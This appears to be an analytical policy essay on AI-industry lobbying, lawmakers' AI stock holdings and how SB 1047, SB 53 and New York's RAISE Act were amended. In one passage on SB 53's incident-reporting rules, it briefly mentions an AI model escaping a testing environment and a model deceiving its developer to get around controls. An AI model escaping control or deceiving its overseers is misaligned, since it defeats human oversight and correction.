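When House Democrats set up their AI commission in December 2025, Shaw and Moore (2025), in *The Democrats’ New AI Panel Is Led by Big Tech Allies*, singled out Gottheimer, who owned millions of dollars of stock in companies that wanted to block state AI laws. He had also introduced a bill with Republican French Hill to let financial firms test AI products under looser rules and without the usual threat of enforcement. In January, the Revolving Door Project (2026), which tracks corporate influence on government, told Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries it was disappointed that he had chosen members close to Big Tech. Goldstein (2026), in *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party’s AI Plan*, later raised the super PACs' election spending as a further concern.

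Gottheimer is a former Microsoft executive, which may explain some of his shares and some of his views. His spokesman says a manager has had full control of his investments since before he took office in 2017. Another spokesperson told the Associated Press in March 2025 that Gottheimer was working with ethics officials on a blind trust (Fortune, 2025). He was still waiting for approval of the trust after his account bought more chip-related stocks in October 2026, according to a CNBC report reposted as VoteWiser's *Josh Gottheimer*. The October purchases it lists were worth at most $15,000 each, which is small compared with his portfolio of at least $8.5 million.

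The commission's work doesn't fit the charge very well. With Gottheimer as a co-chair, it found the draft Great American AI Act inadequate, even though the draft would have limited state laws, as the companies wanted. He may have been outvoted, or may have wanted different changes than his colleagues did. His bill on financial AI fits better, but it would mainly benefit banks and other financial firms rather than Microsoft or Nvidia.

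Georgetown University students counted 4,787 trades in Khanna's disclosures for January 2025 to October 2026, the most in Congress, according to Skinner (2026), in *Khanna, Armstrong, McCaul*. Khanna says the trades take place in a diversified trust that belongs to his wife's family and that he doesn't control.

The number of trades is a bad measure of a conflict of interest. Khanna's trades average about ten per trading day, which looks much more like a professional manager adjusting a large portfolio than a politician acting on tips. A lawmaker who bought $5 million of Nvidia stock and kept it would add only one trade to the count, despite having a far larger stake in what Congress did.

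Khanna's position on chip exports is more relevant. He represents Nvidia's district, his family bought Nvidia stock ten times in 2025, and he told NOTUS that the US should sell China chips less powerful than its most advanced ones, which would help Nvidia. Rep. Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican, has advocated strong export controls on AI chips even though his family also held Nvidia shares. His lawyer said a manager had bought them for his wife without her direction. The two families had similar financial interests but the districts had very different ones, so the district seems at least as good an explanation of the men's disagreement as the shares.

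Other lawmakers have acted against their households' investments. Sen. Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, proposed a tax on data centers' receipts while his wife held over $1 million each in Nvidia and Alphabet, according to Pirate Wires. In *Four senators bought AI stock while Senate considered deregulating AI*, the ethics watchdog CREW found that the households of Jerry Moran, Shelley Moore Capito, John Fetterman and John Boozman bought Google stock in May 2025, when technology companies were lobbying for the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Moran's and Capito's households bought theirs on the day OpenAI's Sam Altman testified to the two senators' committee. Yet all four senators voted to remove the moratorium from the budget bill. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote to keep it.

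These examples show that owning AI shares doesn't determine a lawmaker's position. Neither they nor Pelosi's opposition to SB 1047 can establish whether lawmakers with shares tend to side with the industry. A 99–1 vote is also weak evidence about investors, since nearly all senators voted the same way whether or not they owned shares.

### Sacks and Trump

Executive officials face a stricter rule than members of Congress, but they can get waivers. David Sacks needed waivers to serve as Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency while keeping investments in both. In *U.S. crypto czar’s $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood*, Weiss (2025) reported that Sacks and his firm, Craft Ventures, had sold more than $200 million of crypto holdings, of which at least $85 million was his own. Michigan Public (2025) reported that Sacks also sold shares in Amazon, Meta and xAI, but that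 he and the firm kept more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI.

The White House granted Sacks separate waivers for crypto and AI. It found that his remaining investments were "not so substantial" as to influence his work, according to a New York Times investigation, *Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025). The crypto waiver put his private investments in digital-asset companies at under 3.8% of his investment assets, according to a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee. That percentage doesn't show how much money is involved. For someone with $500 million in investment assets, 3.8% would be $19 million. Sacks's public filings don't give the value of his remaining AI and crypto stakes or say when he sold the others, so outsiders can't check the White House's judgment. Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington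 University in St. Louis, told NPR that these were "sham ethics waivers".

Sacks also held the job as a special government employee, a temporary status that allows at most 130 days of work in a year. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, and others asked in a letter how many days he had served (Senator Warren's office, 2025). In October 2026, Trump named Jay Clayton as his new AI czar (Duster, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*). A month later, Hashim (2026) still described Sacks as a Trump AI adviser in *Innovation Council’s directors include execs at David Sacks’ VC firm*. Hashim also showed that two senior executives of Craft Ventures, Sacks's venture capital firm, were directors of a political group that wants less AI regulation.

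Sacks's conflict of interest was probably more serious than that of a typical member of Congress. He had far more influence over policy than a House member with one vote out of 435, and the December 2025 order on state AI laws gave his office a role in drafting a proposal for Congress to override those laws. Still, he had invested in technology startups for years before he joined the government, and an investor with his views would probably have opposed state regulation anyway. Section 208 avoids this problem by restricting officials with a financial interest without requiring proof that the interest changed their minds.

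The president has even more power, and section 208 doesn't cover him. In August 2026, Warren and other lawmakers wrote to Trump about 3,555 trades that he or someone acting for him had made in the first three months of the year, worth up to half a billion dollars. The letter, published by Senator Warren's office (2026), lists purchases on January 6 of up to $1 million in Nvidia stock and up to $100,000 in stock of its competitor AMD. A week later, the administration loosened export controls on both companies' chips. Another purchase of at least $1 million in Nvidia stock took place on February 10, the day Vice President Vance announced approval to sell 41,000 Nvidia chips to a project in Armenia.

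The timing is weaker evidence than it seems. Trump had said publicly in December 2025 that he would let Nvidia sell the main chip in question to China, so other investors could have bought in January for the same reason. His accounts also made about 50 trades per market day. At that rate, they would make about 250 in the week before any announcement, and some would precede good news by chance. The letter lists purchases that came before favorable decisions, but a fair test would also count purchases before unfavorable decisions and sales before favorable ones. The letter itself contains a possible example of such a sale. Trump's accounts sold up to $5.3 million of stock in Palantir, a data analysis company, in February and bought back only about a tenth as much in March, before he praised the company in April.

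None of this removes the conflict. A president who can raise a company's value with a single announcement can profit from his shares much more directly than any legislator can.

### What researchers have found about money and votes

In *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003), Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder reviewed about 40 studies of donations and votes in Congress. In three out of four instances, donations had no statistically significant effect or had the opposite of the expected effect. In their own analysis, legislators' votes depended almost entirely on their beliefs, their party and their voters. They also thought companies would give far more if donations bought policy. Candidates, parties and groups spent about $3 billion on the 2000 elections, when the federal government was spending nearly $2 trillion a year.

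The other quarter of the results were significant and in the expected direction, but if donations had no effect, chance alone would produce such results only about one time in forty. Some of them probably reflect donors giving to legislators who already agreed with them, or journals preferring to publish positive findings, but some may be real effects of donations. The review came out seven years before super PACs existed, so it covers capped donations and offers little evidence about a group that threatens to spend millions against a legislator.

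Studies of final votes may also miss some effects of donations. *Buying Time* (1990), by Richard Hall and Frank Wayman, examined three House committees and found that donations were related to how much work members did on a bill behind the scenes. A member who receives industry money might vote as expected but put more effort into securing an exemption.

*Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, a 2016 paper by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, reports an experiment in which a political organization asked 191 congressional offices to meet with local members. All the members who wanted to attend were campaign donors, but the organization randomly chose which offices to tell. When an office knew that the visitors were donors, senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often. Because the choice was random, differences between the offices can't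 easily explain the result, as they might in most other studies of money in politics. The experiment doesn't show whether the meetings changed anyone's position, but it supports the watchdogs' argument that money affects whom lawmakers hear from.

In *Quid Pro Quo?* (2020), Anthony Fowler, Haritz Garro and Jörg Spenkuch compared companies that had donated to candidates who barely won with companies that had donated to candidates who barely lost. If a friendly politician were worth a lot to a donor, the winners' donors should have gained value on the stock market, but the study found no evidence that they did. This result is an average across many companies and elections, so it doesn't rule out a large favor in a rare case.

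Research on personal investments gives more support to the critics. In *The Personal Wealth Interests of Politicians and Government Intervention in the Economy* (2019), Ahmed Tahoun and Laurence van Lent found that members of Congress with more of their own wealth in financial firms were more likely to vote for the 2008 bank bailout. Jordan Carr Peterson and Christian Grose, in *The Private Interests of Public Officials* (2021), also found a relationship between members' investments and their votes on financial regulation.

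The bailout is an unusually good case for finding such an effect. The House rejected it 228–205 on September 29, 2008, then passed a revised version 263–171 four days later. Many members therefore had a real choice. The S&P 500 fell almost 9% on the day of the first vote, so a member with bank shares could see immediately what a "no" vote might cost. By contrast, after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the shares of the large AI companies rose no more than the Nasdaq.

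### What a vote is worth to a shareholder

If a House member's household owns Microsoft shares worth $100,001 to $250,000, one of the bands on the disclosure form, it would gain about $1,000 to $2,500 if the defeat of an AI bill raised the share price by 1%. That is a generous assumption, because Microsoft is worth about $3 trillion and the bill would have to cost it around $30 billion. If the price rose by 0.01%, or $300 million in company value, the household would gain about $10 to $25.

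| Household's AI shares | Gain if prices rise 0.01% | Gain if prices rise 1% |
|---|---|---|
| $100,001 to $250,000 | $10 to $25 | $1,000 to $2,500 |
| Gottheimer, $8.5 million to $38 million | $850 to $3,800 | $85,000 to $380,000 |
| Pelosi in 2023, $16 million to $80 million | $1,600 to $8,000 | $160,000 to $800,000 |

For most members these are small amounts beside a salary of $174,000, but for the few with very large portfolios they may not be.

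A super PAC can put much more money into a race. OpenAI's president, Andreessen Horowitz and other donors started the super PAC Leading the Future with at least $100 million, according to The Tech Oversight Project's *Countdown in Sacramento, Big Tech's Super PAC Surge*. That is enough to spend $5 million against each of 20 legislators. Five million dollars is at least 2,000 times what the household with the Microsoft shares would gain.

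The comparison isn't quite fair, because the legislator doesn't personally lose the $5 million. What the legislator might lose is the seat. The share price also depends on whether the bill fails, whichever way this member votes, while the super PAC can punish the member for the vote itself. If *H* is the value of the shares, *g* the price gain from the bill's defeat and *p* the chance that this one vote decides the outcome, the financial reason to vote "no" is worth

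*p* × *g* × *H*.

A lawmaker with $250,000 of shares that would gain 1% from the outcome of a vote, and a 1-in-100 chance of casting the deciding vote, has an expected gain of $25. Suppose a "yes" vote prompts a super PAC attack that lowers the lawmaker's chance of reelection by two percentage points. If the seat is worth only two years' salary, or $348,000, the expected loss is about $7,000, roughly 280 times the expected gain from the shares. Most politicians value their seats at much more than the salary, so their expected loss would be larger.

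All these numbers except the salary are invented, and different ones would change the ratio a great deal. But shares would be the bigger worry for an ordinary member only if the holdings or the price effect were very large. The calculation changes for someone who can decide the outcome alone, such as a governor with a veto or a president setting export rules, because *p* is then close to 1.

Lawmakers also may not calculate how a bill would affect their investments. A member whose gains on Nvidia shares paid for a house may like the company and trust its executives, even if the bill would barely affect the share price.

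### How to test the claim on an AI vote

A proper test would compare legislators who differ in their investments but are otherwise as similar as possible. For each legislator, a researcher could estimate

chance of voting "no" = *a* + *b* × (AI shares) + *c* × (industry donations) + party + district + committee.

The number *b* measures how much more likely a legislator with more AI shares is to oppose the bill, after allowing for everything else in the equation, and *c* does the same for donations. If *b* is close to zero, AI shares don't predict the vote.

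Each of the other terms controls for a competing explanation. Democrats and Republicans may differ in their investments and their views on regulation. Districts matter because Andrew Eggers and Jens Hainmueller found in *Political Capital* (2014) that members of Congress invest disproportionately in local companies and in companies that donate to them. A representative from Silicon Valley may own Google shares and defend Google because the company is local. Members of the relevant committee hear more from lobbyists than their colleagues do. The researcher should also include each legislator's earlier votes on business regulation, since someone who dislikes regulation may be more inclined to buy technology stocks.

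Votes in Congress offer little evidence on whether investments and donations predict how lawmakers act. The House passed the ten-year moratorium 215–214 in May 2025 as a small part of a huge budget bill. All the Democrats who voted were against the bill, so party explains almost the whole result. The Senate's 99–1 vote leaves only one senator to compare with the rest, and the House has not yet voted on the FRONTIER Act.

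SB 1047 would be a better test. The final Assembly vote was 48–16, with 15 members not voting and one of the 80 seats vacant. A bill needs 41 votes to pass no matter how many members vote, so not voting helps defeat it, and legislators often abstain to avoid openly opposing a colleague. A test that counted only the 16 "no" votes could therefore miss almost half of the opposition. California legislators also disclose their investments, so their holdings could be compared with their votes.

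The Assembly is small, though. If one in five of its members owned AI shares, as in Congress, the researcher would be comparing 16 investors with 63 others. The two groups' support for the bill would have to differ by about 27 percentage points for the gap to be unlikely to be due to chance, even before accounting for party or district. In a closely divided House vote, a gap of about 12 points would be enough.

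Nobody appears to have published such a test for any AI bill. Even a clear result would leave some doubt, because no list of controls can capture everything a legislator believes. It would be more convincing to check whether individual legislators' votes on AI change after their households sell the shares.

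## How state frontier AI bills changed between drafting and signature

Companies can influence a bill before the final vote, since sponsors usually rewrite it to win over colleagues, opponents or the governor. Much of this bargaining never appears in a roll call. California and New York publish each version of a bill, and some of the companies' letters are also public, so anyone can compare what those companies asked for with what legislators changed.

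The table covers SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act. In December 2025, Governor Hochul signed the version of the RAISE Act that the legislature had passed in June, on the understanding that legislators would then replace much of it through chapter amendments. She signed those amendments on March 27, 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)* (2026).

| Provision | SB 1047, February 2024 | SB 1047, August 2024 | SB 53, signed September 2025 | RAISE Act, passed June 2025 | RAISE Act, amended March 2026 |
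|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations, or of similar ability | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million | Developers using over 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Developers that spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models | Much as in SB 53 |
| Duties before release | Rule out dangerous abilities, or adopt a safety plan and a means of shutdown before training | Safety plan, tests and means of shutdown; no release at unreasonable risk | Publish a safety plan and a report on each model | Publish a safety plan; no release at unreasonable risk | Much as in SB 53 |
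| Independent audits | "As appropriate" | Yearly from 2026 | None | None | None |
| Liability for harm | Damages | Damages, with a duty of reasonable care | None added | None added | None added |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of development cost, then 30% | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
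| Whistleblower protection | Employees | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on serious safety risks | None | None |
| Enforcing body | Attorney general and a new Frontier Model Division | Attorney general, with a new board overseeing the rules | Attorney general; incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services | Attorney general | Attorney general, with a new office in the Department of Financial Services |

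The most important provision lost was probably the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, which was in both SB 1047 and the June version of the RAISE Act. Neither California's law nor New York's now includes that ban. A company may release such a model as long as it publishes and follows a safety plan and doesn't mislead the public about it.

Penalties also fell sharply. A company that spent $1 billion on computing power to train a model could have faced a penalty of up to $100 million for its first violation of SB 1047, a hundred times the maximum under SB 53. This comparison slightly overstates the drop, because SB 1047's large penalties would have applied only when a violation caused harm or an imminent threat. Under SB 53, a company can be fined for failing to publish its plan even if nobody gets hurt.

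### SB 1047 before the veto

The first version of the bill, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), required developers to decide before training a model whether they could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that it would have a hazardous capability, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. A developer that could exclude this had to certify so under penalty of perjury. One that couldn't needed a safety plan, strong cybersecurity and a way to shut the model down, and had to follow guidance from a proposed Frontier Model Division. The division would have charged developers fees to cover its costs.

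Wiener had narrowed the bill considerably by June 5. The February version covered any model about as capable as one trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024. Developers keep getting the same ability from less computing power, so that definition would eventually have covered quite cheap models. The June text of the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* covered only models that used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million to train. Two weeks later, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection made the bill stricter in some respects. Its analysis, *SB 1047* (2024), describes changes that required independent audits from 2028 and ended the exemption for models that a developer had judged to be safe.

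Anthropic then sought to restructure the bill. In a July 23 letter, Anthropic (2024) argued that nobody yet knew the best way to prevent an AI catastrophe, so the state shouldn't prescribe one. It proposed that companies write and publish their own safety plans, that the state punish them for lying about the plans, and that a company share liability if a catastrophe happened partly because its plan was poor. Anthropic promised to support the bill if Wiener accepted all its amendments, but said it "may or may not" do so if he accepted only some.

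Wiener accepted many of Anthropic's proposed changes in August. He removed the proposed Frontier Model Division and the threat of perjury charges, and limited most civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat. He also dropped a rule, unrelated to catastrophes, that would have made developers and cloud companies publish uniform prices. But he refused to drop the requirement that cloud companies identify customers who buy enough computing power to train a frontier model, and he kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and a catch-all category of "other grave harms". In a second letter, sent to Newsom on August 21, Anthropic (2024) described the result as "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill".

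The abolition of the Frontier Model Division was a smaller concession than it sounds. According to Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, the division's main powers moved to the Government Operations Agency, an existing state agency, and the board overseeing the work grew from five members to nine. Calvin, who worked for one of the bill's sponsors at the time, also lists changes that made the bill stricter, including binding rules for auditors and fines for those who knowingly misrepresented their findings. The final text of the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* started the audits in 2026, two years earlier than the June committee version.

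Anthropic may have had little to do with at least one of the changes it appeared to win. The company wanted courts to consider the quality of a developer's safety plan when deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care, and the August text required this. But Wiener and his staff had the idea at least five months before Anthropic's letter. The February text already required the Frontier Model Division to draft jury instructions that took account of how rigorous a plan was and how it compared with other developers' plans.

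Calvin attributes the August changes to "productive conversations" with industry, academics and open-source developers. Some of the changes do look like improvements, though a sponsor has reason to describe a retreat as one. Wiener replaced a promise of "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe with a duty of "reasonable care", a standard courts already use in injury cases. He also let companies specify their tests before releasing a model instead of before training it, when they might not know which tests they'd need. A sponsor could have made either change after an engineer or a law professor pointed out the problem.

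Wiener also had a political reason to listen to Anthropic. Most of the large labs opposed the bill, and Newsom would find it easier to sign if a leading developer said that companies could comply. Anthropic got half of what it wanted and, in exchange, told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. A company can influence a bill this way without giving anyone money, because its approval is useful. A small AI safety nonprofit's approval would have helped Wiener much less, so this kind of influence is also unequal.

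The amendments didn't win over the bill's critics in Congress. Lofgren and Eshoo acknowledged the improvements on August 19 but still saw "substantial problems".

### Newsom's veto

In September 2024, Newsom warned at Dreamforce, a conference run by the software company Salesforce, that the bill could "have a chilling effect on the industry", TheWrap reported. He vetoed it on September 29.

Companies had asked Newsom in writing to veto SB 1047. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) called the bill's requirements premature and said they duplicated federal efforts. Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill but rejected much of the Chamber's reasoning in his veto message. He wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and that "a California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing.

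His main objection was that SB 1047 regulated models by their size. A small, specialized model might be just as dangerous, he argued, while a large one might be used for harmless tasks. Focusing on the largest models could therefore give the public "a false sense of security". He also wanted regulation to rest on more evidence about what AI systems can do.

SB 53 kept SB 1047's threshold of 10²⁶ operations and added one based on revenue, so it covers smaller, specialized models no better than SB 1047 did. This suggests that Newsom's argument about size was not decisive in his veto. SB 53 also dropped the liability for harm, which companies had attacked. Newsom did not mention that liability in his veto message, and even called for "severe consequences for bad actors". The most natural reading is that his published reasons were incomplete and that he also cared about the burden on companies,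 as he had said at Dreamforce. The changes don't show whether he cared because of donors, jobs, tax revenue or a sincere belief that the bill would slow down useful research.

Overriding a veto, which California legislators have not done since around 1980, takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate. SB 1047 had received 48 and 30. Even if every supporter had voted to override, the Assembly would have been six votes short, so Wiener's next bill needed Newsom's signature.

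### SB 53 and the end of the audits

After the veto, Newsom turned to Fei-Fei Li, whom opponents of SB 1047 had often cited, and to other researchers and industry leaders, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Li led the resulting working group with Jennifer Tour Chayes, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court.

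Newsom put an opponent of the bill in charge of a group studying the subject, but the group's June 2025 report called for more transparency from companies, mandatory incident reports and stronger whistleblower protection. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* noted that the report's recommendations "mostly mirrored" the policies Newsom had just vetoed. The main exception was liability, which the report barely discussed.

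The working group therefore explains much of SB 53. The version that the Senate passed 37–0 in May 2025 dealt only with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. Wiener added the safety plans and incident reports in July, after the group had finished. One of his messages announcing the change ended with "No liability", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. He probably left liability out to avoid a second veto. Companies did not have to lobby against a liability clause in SB 53, because their campaign against SB 1047 had already succeeded.

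The working group's influence can't explain why SB 53 lost its independent audits, since the group had summed up its approach as "trust but verify". The Assembly's privacy committee added the audits in July despite objections from technology companies, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025). The clause was mild, because audits would have started in 2030 and auditors would only have checked whether a company had substantially followed its own plan, according to the bill's history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). Legislators removed the clause about six weeks after adding it.

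By September 5, California legislators had also raised SB 53's revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and let companies give the state confidential assessments of models used only internally, instead of publishing them. The official analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), states that the changes were meant "to address opposition concerns".

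That phrase is the best evidence from the three bills that pressure worked, because it comes from the legislature's own staff. The opponents were mostly trade associations. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill outright, while CalChamber, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it unless it was amended. The analysis doesn't identify which group asked for which change. It also isn't evidence that donations were involved, because legislators often compromise with opponents who have given them nothing.

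Some of the less noticeable edits may matter more than the changes to penalties. Legislators rewrote the definition of a critical safety incident so that several kinds count only if someone is harmed. Under SB 53, a developer must report the theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model only if it results in death or bodily injury. An escape from a testing environment like the one Rep. Houchin described in 2026 could go unreported if nobody was hurt. The company would still have to report it if, outside a test designed to provoke deception, the model had deceived its developer to get around controls in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. SB 1047 would have covered any theft or escape of the weights that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

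The public had little chance to object. Because the Assembly had amended the bill so heavily, the privacy committee held another hearing on September 11. Its chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, allowed two witnesses on each side and gave each witness two minutes, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). The Assembly passed the bill on September 12, and the Senate gave final approval on September 13.

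The concessions won less support than one might expect. Eight senators voted against the final text, although none had opposed the much smaller bill in May. The business groups listed in the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) were still opposed on September 9, though some may not have had time to reconsider. But SB 53 received 59 votes in the Assembly and 29 in the Senate, enough in principle to override a veto, and Newsom signed it. KQED headlined its report *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*.

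SB 53 is also weaker than the law Anthropic proposed in 2024, which counts against the claim that Anthropic wrote it. It resembles the first two parts of the company's proposal, under which developers publish plans of their own design and face penalties for misrepresenting them, but it omits the third part, liability after a catastrophe. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 even though it had warned Newsom in August 2024 that transparency alone could let companies "declare very weak safety and security practices" and face only public disapproval.

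### Hochul's rewrite of the RAISE Act

In New York, Governor Hochul proposed the main changes herself. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, she reportedly threatened to veto the RAISE Act unless legislators replaced its entire text with California's law. City & State New York (2025) called her proposal "a complete rewrite" and reported that she first treated it as her best offer, and that legislators thought it weakened the bill too much to accept.

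In December, Hochul and legislators agreed on a final version of the RAISE Act that adopted most of the wording of California's SB 53. Legislators kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and won a new oversight office in New York's Department of Financial Services, but fines fell by 90 percent. The New York Law Journal (2025) concluded that the result "does not advance substantively further" than SB 53. That seems slightly unfair, given the new office and the shorter deadline, but it is true of most of the law. Hochul is not to blame for everything that is missing, however, because the bill's sponsors had removed independent audits and whistleblower protections from early drafts before the legislature voted in June.

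Hochul had a legitimate reason to copy California. A frontier developer sells the same model in both states, and separate paperwork for each state would cost more without necessarily making anyone safer. But she might also have proposed much the same text to please the companies, so the wording alone doesn't reveal her motives.

Her proposal carried the results of lobbying in California over to New York. California legislators had raised the revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalty to satisfy opponents of their bill. When New York adopted California's law as its model, companies got a similar threshold and similarly low fines there. A concession in the first state to pass a law can therefore be worth far more to a company than its effect in that state alone.

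### Matching requests to amendments

The political scientist Amy McKay developed a more systematic way to study this kind of influence. In 2009, interest groups wrote to the Senate Finance Committee to say what they wanted from the health reform that became the Affordable Care Act, and senators on the committee then proposed hundreds of amendments. McKay's *Buying Amendments?* (2020) compared the wording of the letters and amendments to find requests that a senator had taken up. It found that senators were more likely to take up requests from groups whose lobbyists had given them money.

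Her method suits small changes, which she calls microlegislation. A senator's party and voters usually determine the vote on a whole health bill, but few voters have an opinion on how the bill defines a medical device. If donations influence anything, they're most likely to influence details like that. Like other studies of donations, hers can't rule out that the money went to senators who already agreed, and it misses unwritten requests.

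The next table lists important changes to the state AI bills and any earlier letter with a similar request. This is the first half of McKay's method.

| Change | Bill and date | Earlier written request |
|---|---|---|
| Only models costing over $100 million | SB 1047, by June 2024 | Not known |
| No Frontier Model Division | SB 1047, August 2024 | Anthropic, July 2024 |
| Most civil penalties only for harm or imminent threat | SB 1047, August 2024 | Anthropic, July 2024 |
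| No duties for people who spend under $10 million modifying a model | SB 1047, August 2024 | Anthropic, July 2024, which wanted a higher limit for the most expensive models |
| Audits from 2026 instead of 2028 | SB 1047, August 2024 | Not known |
| No audits | SB 53, by September 2025 | TechNet, August 2025, about a different bill |
| No whistleblower protection for contractors | SB 53, September 2025 | Anthropic, July 2024, about SB 1047 |
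| Maximum penalty of $1 million instead of $10 million | SB 53, September 2025 | Not known |
| State may accept some federal rules in place of its own | SB 53, September 2025 | OpenAI, August 2025, which wanted much more |
| California's wording in place of most of the June text | RAISE Act, March 2026 | Hochul's own proposal |

Someone may still have asked for a change listed as "not known." Transformer heard that companies were making most of their complaints about SB 53 in Wiener's office rather than in public. McKay's method would miss all of those conversations, and the largest companies can probably get meetings most easily.

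The match on audits is loose. In August 2025, TechNet (2025) and other groups wrote that "third-party auditor requirements should be fully deleted" from AB 1018, a California bill about automated decisions. They argued that hardly any AI auditors existed and that audits could expose companies' secrets. TechNet also wanted changes to SB 53, so it is reasonable to guess that it disliked that bill's audits for the same reasons, but the letter does not mention those audits.

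OpenAI's request only partly matched the final bill. On August 11, 2025, the company asked Newsom to treat a developer as complying with California's rules if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The final bill lets the Office of Emergency Services accept certain federal rules in place of the state's own incident reports. It doesn't accept the European code, and signing a federal agreement isn't enough. In a simple count of matches, this would be a success for OpenAI, even though the company didn't get most of what it wanted.

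In a July 2024 letter, Anthropic proposed "increasing the time for reporting safety incidents from 72 hours to 15 days". It argued that a short deadline would distract people trying to deal with the incident. Wiener kept the 72-hour deadline in SB 1047, but a year later he wrote a 15-day deadline into SB 53. Anthropic mentioned the deadline when it endorsed SB 53 that September.

Wiener had received Anthropic's request and later used the same 15-day deadline, which is decent evidence that he took the company's suggestion. But Anthropic and Wiener could both have borrowed the figure from the European Union's AI Act, which the EU published eleven days before Anthropic sent its letter. The Act sets a general limit of 15 days for reporting serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems. Unlike Anthropic's proposal, Wiener's later bill also requires a report within 24 hours when an incident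 puts lives in imminent danger, which is stricter than SB 1047 was.

In New York, Hochul proposed adopting California's text, including its 15-day deadline, but legislators insisted on 72 hours. They had heard the industry's objections and still chose the shorter deadline, which weakens any suggestion that it was unworkable. The outcome also shows that a governor who threatens a veto doesn't win on every clause.

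Applying the second half of McKay's method, which concerns donations, would take much more work. A researcher would need every group's requests on these bills, not only Anthropic's, and each group's donations to Wiener and to members of the committees that amended the bills. The researcher could then test whether legislators granted donors' requests more often than similar requests from groups that gave nothing. The exact match on 15 days suggests that Wiener listened to Anthropic, but it doesn't show whether legislators favored donors. He may have listened because the company knew more than he did about handling incidents.

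### Access to the two governors

Newsom and Hochul had more influence over the final texts than any legislator, so companies had good reason to concentrate on them. Most of the public information concerns Newsom. In 2025 Transformer named Ron Conway, Newsom's ally from the recall election, as someone who might persuade him that SB 53 was too similar to the bill he had vetoed. The same article cited a Politico report that over the previous year OpenAI had hired more than half a dozen lobbyists with links to the Democratic Party. They included Chris Lehane, who signed the company's August request to Newsom.

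Before Newsom decided on SB 53, Jim Steyer, the founder of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, said of him, "He needs money from the tech industry." Many people expected Newsom to run for president in 2028, which would require an expensive national campaign. But his ambitions could also have given him a reason to sign the bill. Transformer pointed to polls in which most Democratic voters in California didn't trust AI developers to regulate themselves, and Newsom's wife publicly supported AI regulation. Newsom signed SB 53 despite his friendship with Conway and OpenAI's lobbying. He might have done so because legislators had already removed what the companies disliked most, in which case his signature is weak evidence that he was independent of the industry.

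The office of New York Sen. Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored the RAISE Act with Bores, announced the signing as a win "despite millions in lobbying by Big Tech firms" in *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (New York State Senate, 2025). Lobbying spending measures how hard companies tried, and a sponsor has an interest in making the opposition sound formidable. A researcher could use New York's lobbying reports to count how many companies contacted Hochul's office between June, when the bill passed, and December, when she demanded her rewrite. The reports wouldn't show what anyone said, but if contacts rose sharply just before she made her proposal, company pressure would become a more convincing explanation for it than a wish to match California.

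### Audits in Illinois

Industry pressure did not keep independent audits out of state law. California dropped them in 2025, but Illinois's SB 315 of July 2026 requires them and gives auditors a task very close to the one that California's deleted clause would have given them from 2030.

Illinois requires audits and California doesn't, but the companies affected are mostly the same, so their wish to avoid audits can't explain the difference. Illinois has far fewer AI companies to lose, which fits the view that Californian politicians were protecting local employers as much as donors. Illinois legislators also acted later, when they could cite existing laws in California and New York and a growing list of AI incidents. Companies may still avoid the Illinois audits if Congress passes the FRONTIER Act, though the largest developers would then face its stricter federal review.

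## What blocked federal AI legislation in Congress, 2025 to 2026

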